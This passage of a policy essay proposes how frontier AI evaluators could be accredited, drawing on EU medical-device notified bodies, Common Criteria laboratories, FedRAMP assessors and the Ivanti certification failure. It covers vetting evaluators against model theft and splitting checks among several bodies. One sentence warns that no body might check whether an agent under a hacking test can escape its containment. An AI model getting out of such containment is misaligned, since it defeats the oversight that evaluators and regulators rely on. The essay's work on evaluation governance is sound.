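The scandal is therefore weaker evidence against mutual recognition than it first appears. TÜV Rheinland was a large, established certifier, and the law required too little of certifiers everywhere in the Union. Better evidence that standards varied came in 2012, when British journalists invented a hip implant resembling models already withdrawn as dangerous and found a certifier willing to approve it.

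In 2013 the European Commission tightened the system. When a country wanted to designate a certifier as a notified body, experts from the Commission and two other countries would join the assessment, so officials who had been lenient with local certifiers now had foreign colleagues present. Certifiers also came under pressure to make unannounced visits.

The number of notified bodies certifying medical devices in the EU fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2018. Some lost their designation or had it narrowed, while others left because stricter rules made the work less profitable. A new law then required all of them to qualify again. Only about 20 had done so when the law took effect in May 2021, and manufacturers had to queue. In 2023 the EU gave many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because there were too few notified bodies to handle the work. By 2025 the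 number had recovered to about 50.

Such a shortage would be even more harmful in AI evaluation. If a country relied on five foreign evaluators and stricter enforcement later removed two, it might have nobody left to run a demanding biology test. Joint assessments would be much easier to introduce at the start. Sending two foreign specialists to each of five applicants for three days would take 30 working days of their time, and their governments would have good reason to accept evaluators that their own specialists had helped assess.

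## Dividing the work among several bodies

When foreign specialists join an assessment, several organisations share one decision. A government can also split accreditation into separate jobs and give each to the organisation best able to do it, since none of the three candidates is good at everything an accreditor has to do. Two American security programmes have divided the work this way for years.

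### Eight jobs

| Job | What someone has to find out or decide | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | What evaluators must be able to do | Legislators for the aims and limits, technical bodies for the detail |
| Checking management and impartiality | Who owns, runs and pays the evaluator | General accreditation body |
| Judging technical competence | Whether its staff can bring out what a model can do | Government AI institute |
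| Security vetting | Whether a thief could reach a model through the evaluator | National-security agency |
| Assigning work | Which evaluator examines which developer | Separate fund |
| Inspecting finished work | Whether the evidence supports the report | Dedicated oversight body |
| Withdrawing approval | Whether an evaluator should stop work | Whoever granted the approval |
| Hearing appeals | Whether a refusal or withdrawal was right | Panel with no part in the first decision |

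Evaluators need security vetting because deep access to an unreleased model makes them a good target for spies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists to sort the dangers into seven kinds, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that outlasts the evaluation. The paper, which Google supported, assigns countermeasures to developers, evaluators or both, but someone still has to check that the evaluator has done its share. Kalkar and colleagues would give this job to the body that approves evaluators or to a contractor it trusts, and would vet individual staff as well as the organisation. A security agency would probably do it better, since it knows more about who is trying to steal models.

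### Separating those who set, apply and pay for rules

Kalkar and colleagues divide the work according to four principles:

- Evaluators supply evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about it.
- The people who set the rules do not apply them.
- The people who apply the rules do not police themselves.
- The people who pay for evaluations do not control them.

The reasons for dividing the work are mostly familiar. For example, an evaluator that wrote the standard for its own work could write one it already met. But under the proposed scheme, the same oversight body would approve evaluators and inspect their finished work, so inspectors who found an evaluator incompetent would also expose their colleagues' mistake in approving it. It would be better to give the two jobs to different organisations, or at least to staff with different managers.

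Dividing the work can delay evaluations, because the scheme involves 15 kinds of participant, from legislators to the public. For example, an evaluator in the second week of a hacking test might see the model use an unexpected technique and want ten more days and some extra logs. The oversight body would review the change of scope, and the fund's administrator would presumably have to approve the money. If the developer refused to provide the logs, an arbitration authority would settle the dispute. If each decision took a week, the evaluator would wait three weeks to do ten days' work, and at Anthropic's 2026 pace another model would be nearly ready for release.

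That much delay is reasonable before ending an evaluator's business, but not before reading some logs. The scheme could give each evaluator a small reserve of time and money to spend without prior approval, and require the evaluator to explain afterwards how it was used.

### How Common Criteria laboratories win approval

The Common Criteria are security requirements for computer products such as firewalls and operating systems. Six governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Germany, developed them. When American agencies buy commercial security products for national security systems, they must choose from a list kept by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs. Private laboratories test the products. NVLAP, a NIST program, accredits these laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025, while NIAP approves them and reviews their work.

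Leaman (2014), in *NVLAP Common Criteria Testing*, sets out the order of events for a new laboratory:

1. The laboratory tells NIAP that it intends to apply, then sends NVLAP its application and quality manual.
2. NVLAP reviews the documents and visits, typically for two days, to check the staff, equipment and management.
3. Once the laboratory has corrected any faults, NVLAP tells NIAP that it is ready for a proficiency test.
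4. The laboratory carries out a real, paid evaluation of a commercial product while NIAP's validators supervise.
5. NIAP reports the outcome to NVLAP, which decides whether to accredit the laboratory. NIAP then certifies the product.

NIAP must approve the choice of product, because an easy one would prove little about the laboratory. Neither the laboratory nor its parent company may have done consulting work on the product. The manufacturer takes a risk by hiring an unproven laboratory, so NIAP advises manufacturers to make sure they can take the results to an accredited laboratory if the candidate fails. An AI scheme could adopt the same arrangements.

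NIAP monitors laboratories after accreditation. NIST (2018) increased the required supervised evaluations from one every two years to one a year. According to NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013, updated 2025), NIAP gives a laboratory points for problems in its work, and the laboratory must stay below 12 points over two years. NVLAP renews accreditation annually and visits the laboratory at the first renewal and every two years after that. NVLAP may suspend a laboratory immediately if key staff leave.

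Evaluations under the National Information Assurance Partnership began in 2000, and an early NSA announcement named four approved laboratories. By September 2025 there were nine, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025). This slow growth is a reason to doubt that there will be dozens of accredited frontier evaluators within a few years.

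### What the recognition arrangement covers

Thirty-five nations belonged to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement in July 2025, up from 26 in 2013. They recognise products certified by other members, which goes further than the accreditors' arrangement described earlier. Canada divides the work much as the United States does. Its laboratories need ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and must also meet the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's own requirements, according to the Centre's *Common Criteria*.

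Countries can more easily recognise each other's evaluations when the evaluations are lighter. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, and an archived notice from NIAP states that the United States recognised foreign evaluations at levels 1 to 4. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria program instructions* now put the limit at level 2 for technologies that have no suitable protection profile (a set of security requirements for one type of product). Countries might similarly accept each other's standard hacking tests long before they accept each other's deep audits of developers.

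### How vulnerable products got onto the list

According to the inspector general's report, in February 2024 NIAP certified two products that control access to computer networks, both made by the software company Ivanti. Attackers were already exploiting weaknesses in them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 October 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for known weaknesses |
| 15 December 2023 | It finishes its evaluation reports |
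| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious weaknesses |
| 29 January 2024 | The NSA issues an emergency directive about the products |
| 6 February 2024 | After a warning from NIAP, the laboratory searches again and does limited retesting |
| 8 February 2024 | Ivanti discloses a fifth weakness |
| 23 February 2024 | NIAP certifies both products |

NIAP relied on the laboratory's report that Ivanti had patched the weaknesses. Its officials said they did not know about the fifth weakness, and the rules did not require them to search again before certifying. They also had access to the NSA's directives but were not required to look for any that applied to the product. The NSA runs NIAP, so this failure happened largely inside one agency, and merging the bodies would not have prevented it. A rule requiring a named person to make these checks on the day of the decision might have stopped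 it.

The certificate for one of the products also covered less than buyers might have assumed. Ivanti sold it as a virtual private network, used for secure remote access, but chose to have it tested as a general network device. In 2025 NIAP began requiring manufacturers to include a product's core feature in the evaluation. An AI developer that could choose the scope of its own evaluation might similarly leave out the tools that make its model dangerous.

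Correcting the list took even longer than getting a product onto it. The inspector general's office told NIAP about the problem in May 2024, but both products were still listed at the end of July 2025. NSA officials said NIAP had no policy for removing them, although its manual provided for withdrawing certificates. NIAP then removed the versions it had certified in 2024 but left two newer versions on the list. It agreed to search for new weaknesses before each certification, and to show buyers by February 2026 which features it had tested.

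These mistakes concerned product certificates, and the report does not suggest that NVLAP was wrong to accredit the laboratory. But an AI scheme could easily make the same mistakes with its list of approved evaluators.

### How FedRAMP recognises assessors

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services. Private assessors examine the services. According to FedRAMP, agencies use the assessors' findings to decide whether to authorise a service. FedRAMP's marketplace has listed roughly 40 assessors in recent years.

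An organisation that wants to become a FedRAMP assessor first goes to the accreditor A2LA, which checks that the organisation complies with ISO/IEC 17020 and that its staff are technically competent. The organisation must spend at least a year in A2LA's ordinary cybersecurity programme before FedRAMP will consider it. A2LA does most of the checking and makes a recommendation, but FedRAMP, a government programme, makes the final decision.

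FedRAMP (2026) put new rules into force on 4 July:

- A2LA reviews each assessor every year and reassesses it fully every two years.
- An assessor has 75 days to correct faults. If it takes longer, the public marketplace shows that it is in remediation.
- It must complete at least two assessments every two years.
- It may not assess a cloud service within two years of advising on it.
- It loses recognition as soon as A2LA reports that its accreditation has lapsed, and can never regain recognition after a second revocation.

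The minimum workload keeps assessors in practice, but it would limit the number of frontier AI evaluators. If developers needed 12 audits a year, the 24 audits over two years would allow at most 12 evaluators to meet the requirement. A permanent ban after two revocations would also be risky in a field with so few evaluators.

Accredited assessors have not always done good work. FedRAMP describes a meeting about incomplete work, which had forced assessors to resubmit security packages several times. The assessors complained that training junior staff was too expensive for them to expand their teams. FedRAMP and A2LA responded by revising the training rules to lower the cost while keeping assessors competent. An AI scheme would also find it hard to do both.

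FedRAMP and the Common Criteria scheme both let the company being evaluated choose its evaluator, so an AI scheme that copied them would still need a separate way to assign evaluators.

### When one partner runs out of staff

The slowest body in a combined scheme limits how fast the whole scheme can work. NVLAP also accredits laboratories that test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. NIST and Canada's cyber agency run a separate programme that reviews every result. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) reports more than 5,000 validated modules so far.

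In March 2026 that programme had too few staff to help assess new laboratories, so NVLAP stopped accepting applications. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) extended the pause to everyone who had applied since 1 January 2025 and gave no date for reopening. Some laboratories may therefore have waited 14 months before being offered a refund of their fees. The pause did not affect Common Criteria laboratories, but AI evaluators could face a similar one if CAISI, on its present budget, had to watch every new evaluator at work.

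A partner can also leave altogether. NIST's *End-of-Life Announcement* says the institute is closing another validation programme that used NVLAP laboratories. A law that creates a combined AI scheme should therefore name a substitute for each job and set a deadline after which the substitute takes over.

### An illustrative route for a cyber evaluator

No combined scheme for frontier AI exists, so this example is invented. Suppose a company with 12 staff wants a federal licence to test models' hacking abilities. ANAB would check its management, CAISI would check its technical skill, and the NSA would check its security. An office in the Commerce Department would then grant the licence. The agencies have some experience of working together. In October, NSA (2026) announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center had joined CAISI and others in issuing advice on AI incidents.

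| Step | Responsible body | Evidence | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents | ANAB | Quality manual, ownership, contracts, staff records | 2 months (assumed) |
| 2. Visit and corrections | ANAB, with a CAISI specialist | Practice computers, past test records, interviews | 2 days, then up to 75 days |
| 3. Security vetting, during steps 1 and 2 | NSA | Foreign ownership, staff checks, an attempted break-in | 3 months (assumed) |
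| 4. Frozen-model test | CAISI | The evaluator's result for a model with an agreed score | 1 month (assumed) |
| 5. Supervised evaluation | CAISI | Full records of a paid test on a new model | 1 month (assumed), then 10 weeks for review |
| 6. Decisions | ANAB on accreditation, then the Commerce Department on the licence | Results of all the earlier steps | 1 month (assumed) |

The two-day visit comes from NVLAP and the 75 days from FedRAMP. The ten weeks come from NIAP, which took that long, including some retesting, to reach a decision after the laboratory reported on the Ivanti products. The whole route takes about ten months, during which Anthropic would have 12 release dates at its 2026 pace. If the scheme also copied FedRAMP's preliminary year, it would take 22 months, which seems far too long.

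Step 5 depends on a developer agreeing to be the evaluator's first client. If the law required developers to use licensed evaluators, few would pay for an extra test by an unlicensed one. The law should let the supervised evaluation count towards the developer's duties if the evaluator later gains its licence, much as NIAP certifies the product that a new laboratory tested.

### Disagreements and missed checks

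Suppose ANAB is satisfied with the company, but in step 5 CAISI's specialists get twice as many successful break-ins from the same model. ANAB might reply that the evaluator followed its validated procedure exactly. Both bodies could be right, because a laboratory can correctly follow a procedure that is too weak. Each body should make the final decision on the part it assesses, so CAISI's result would be enough to deny the company a licence. The company could appeal to a technical panel, but the licensing office should not be able to overrule CAISI simply because ANAB was satisfied.

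The more dangerous case is when each body thinks the other has checked something. ANAB might leave the hacking test's containment to the NSA because it seems like a security matter. But the NSA might vet only whether outsiders can get in, so neither body would check whether the agent can get out. The Defense Department's cybersecurity programme had a similar problem with assessors' documents.

Some checks also go out of date. If ANAB reviewed the company's contracts in March and the company began advising a developer in June, the licensing office might still approve it in December based on the March review. Problems in ownership declarations could also be missed, even when the declarations are collected on time. A2LA has gathered foreign-ownership forms from FedRAMP's assessors during its annual assessments, and under the 2026 rules assessors are to report the same information to FedRAMP.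 Each organisation could easily assume that the other had read it closely.

Suppose a careful body wrongly approves 20 per cent of weak evaluators and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones. If two such bodies must both approve an evaluator, and their mistakes are independent, they approve only 4 per cent of weak evaluators but reject 19 per cent of good ones. But if each body relaxes because it trusts the other and approves half of the weak evaluators, together they approve 25 per cent, which is worse than the 20 per cent that one careful body would approve alone.

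The remedy is mostly administrative. The scheme should keep a list of every check, the one body responsible for it and the date that body last did it. The licensing office should not decide while any entry is blank. In the final week before deciding, it should repeat the checks that go out of date quickly, such as those on contracts. Evaluators should report important changes to every body at once. Common Criteria laboratories already have to tell both NVLAP and NIAP within 30 days when key staff change.

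### Starting with provisional approval

An evaluator would have to apply by the end of February 2027 to finish a ten-month route before Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and nobody has set up the scheme yet. A staged version could start sooner. The company in the example could receive provisional approval after step 4, about six months in, and do the supervised evaluation as its first licensed job. It would gain full accreditation for the hacking test only after CAISI accepted that evaluation and a separate research body validated the method.

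The company could gain approval one test at a time, so it might be fully accredited to test for simple break-ins and provisionally approved to test for long attacks by teams of agents. This would fit the tiers and specialist endorsements that Brundage and colleagues recommend. While there are only a few reports a year, CAISI could read all of them, as NIAP's validators do for product evaluations. A dedicated inspection body could take over once there were enough reports to justify its staff.

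Critics can object that temporary arrangements tend to become permanent. Developers would already rely on the provisional evaluators, who would have little reason to ask for a validation study that might show their main product doesn't work. An official body can also be slow to remove something even when it has good grounds, as when the Ivanti products stayed on NIAP's list for more than a year after a warning.

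The Common Criteria scheme gives some reason for optimism, since it doubled the frequency of supervised evaluations in 2018. But NIAP required tests of core features only because an inspector general raised questions. A staged AI scheme should therefore have an outside auditor from the start, with the power to publish a list of overdue decisions.

Provisional approval should also carry fewer benefits than full accreditation. It could let an evaluator work without giving it immunity from lawsuits or giving its clients any advantage in court, so that both would want the method validated. The validation studies also need funding. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their pooled fund for proficiency tests and reusable methods, and a staged scheme should commit that money before it approves any evaluator.

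If the research body is late with a validation study, the scheme could grant the single extension suggested earlier and publish the reason. If the study is still unfinished when the extension ends, approval should lapse only for the unvalidated test, so the evaluator can continue its other work.
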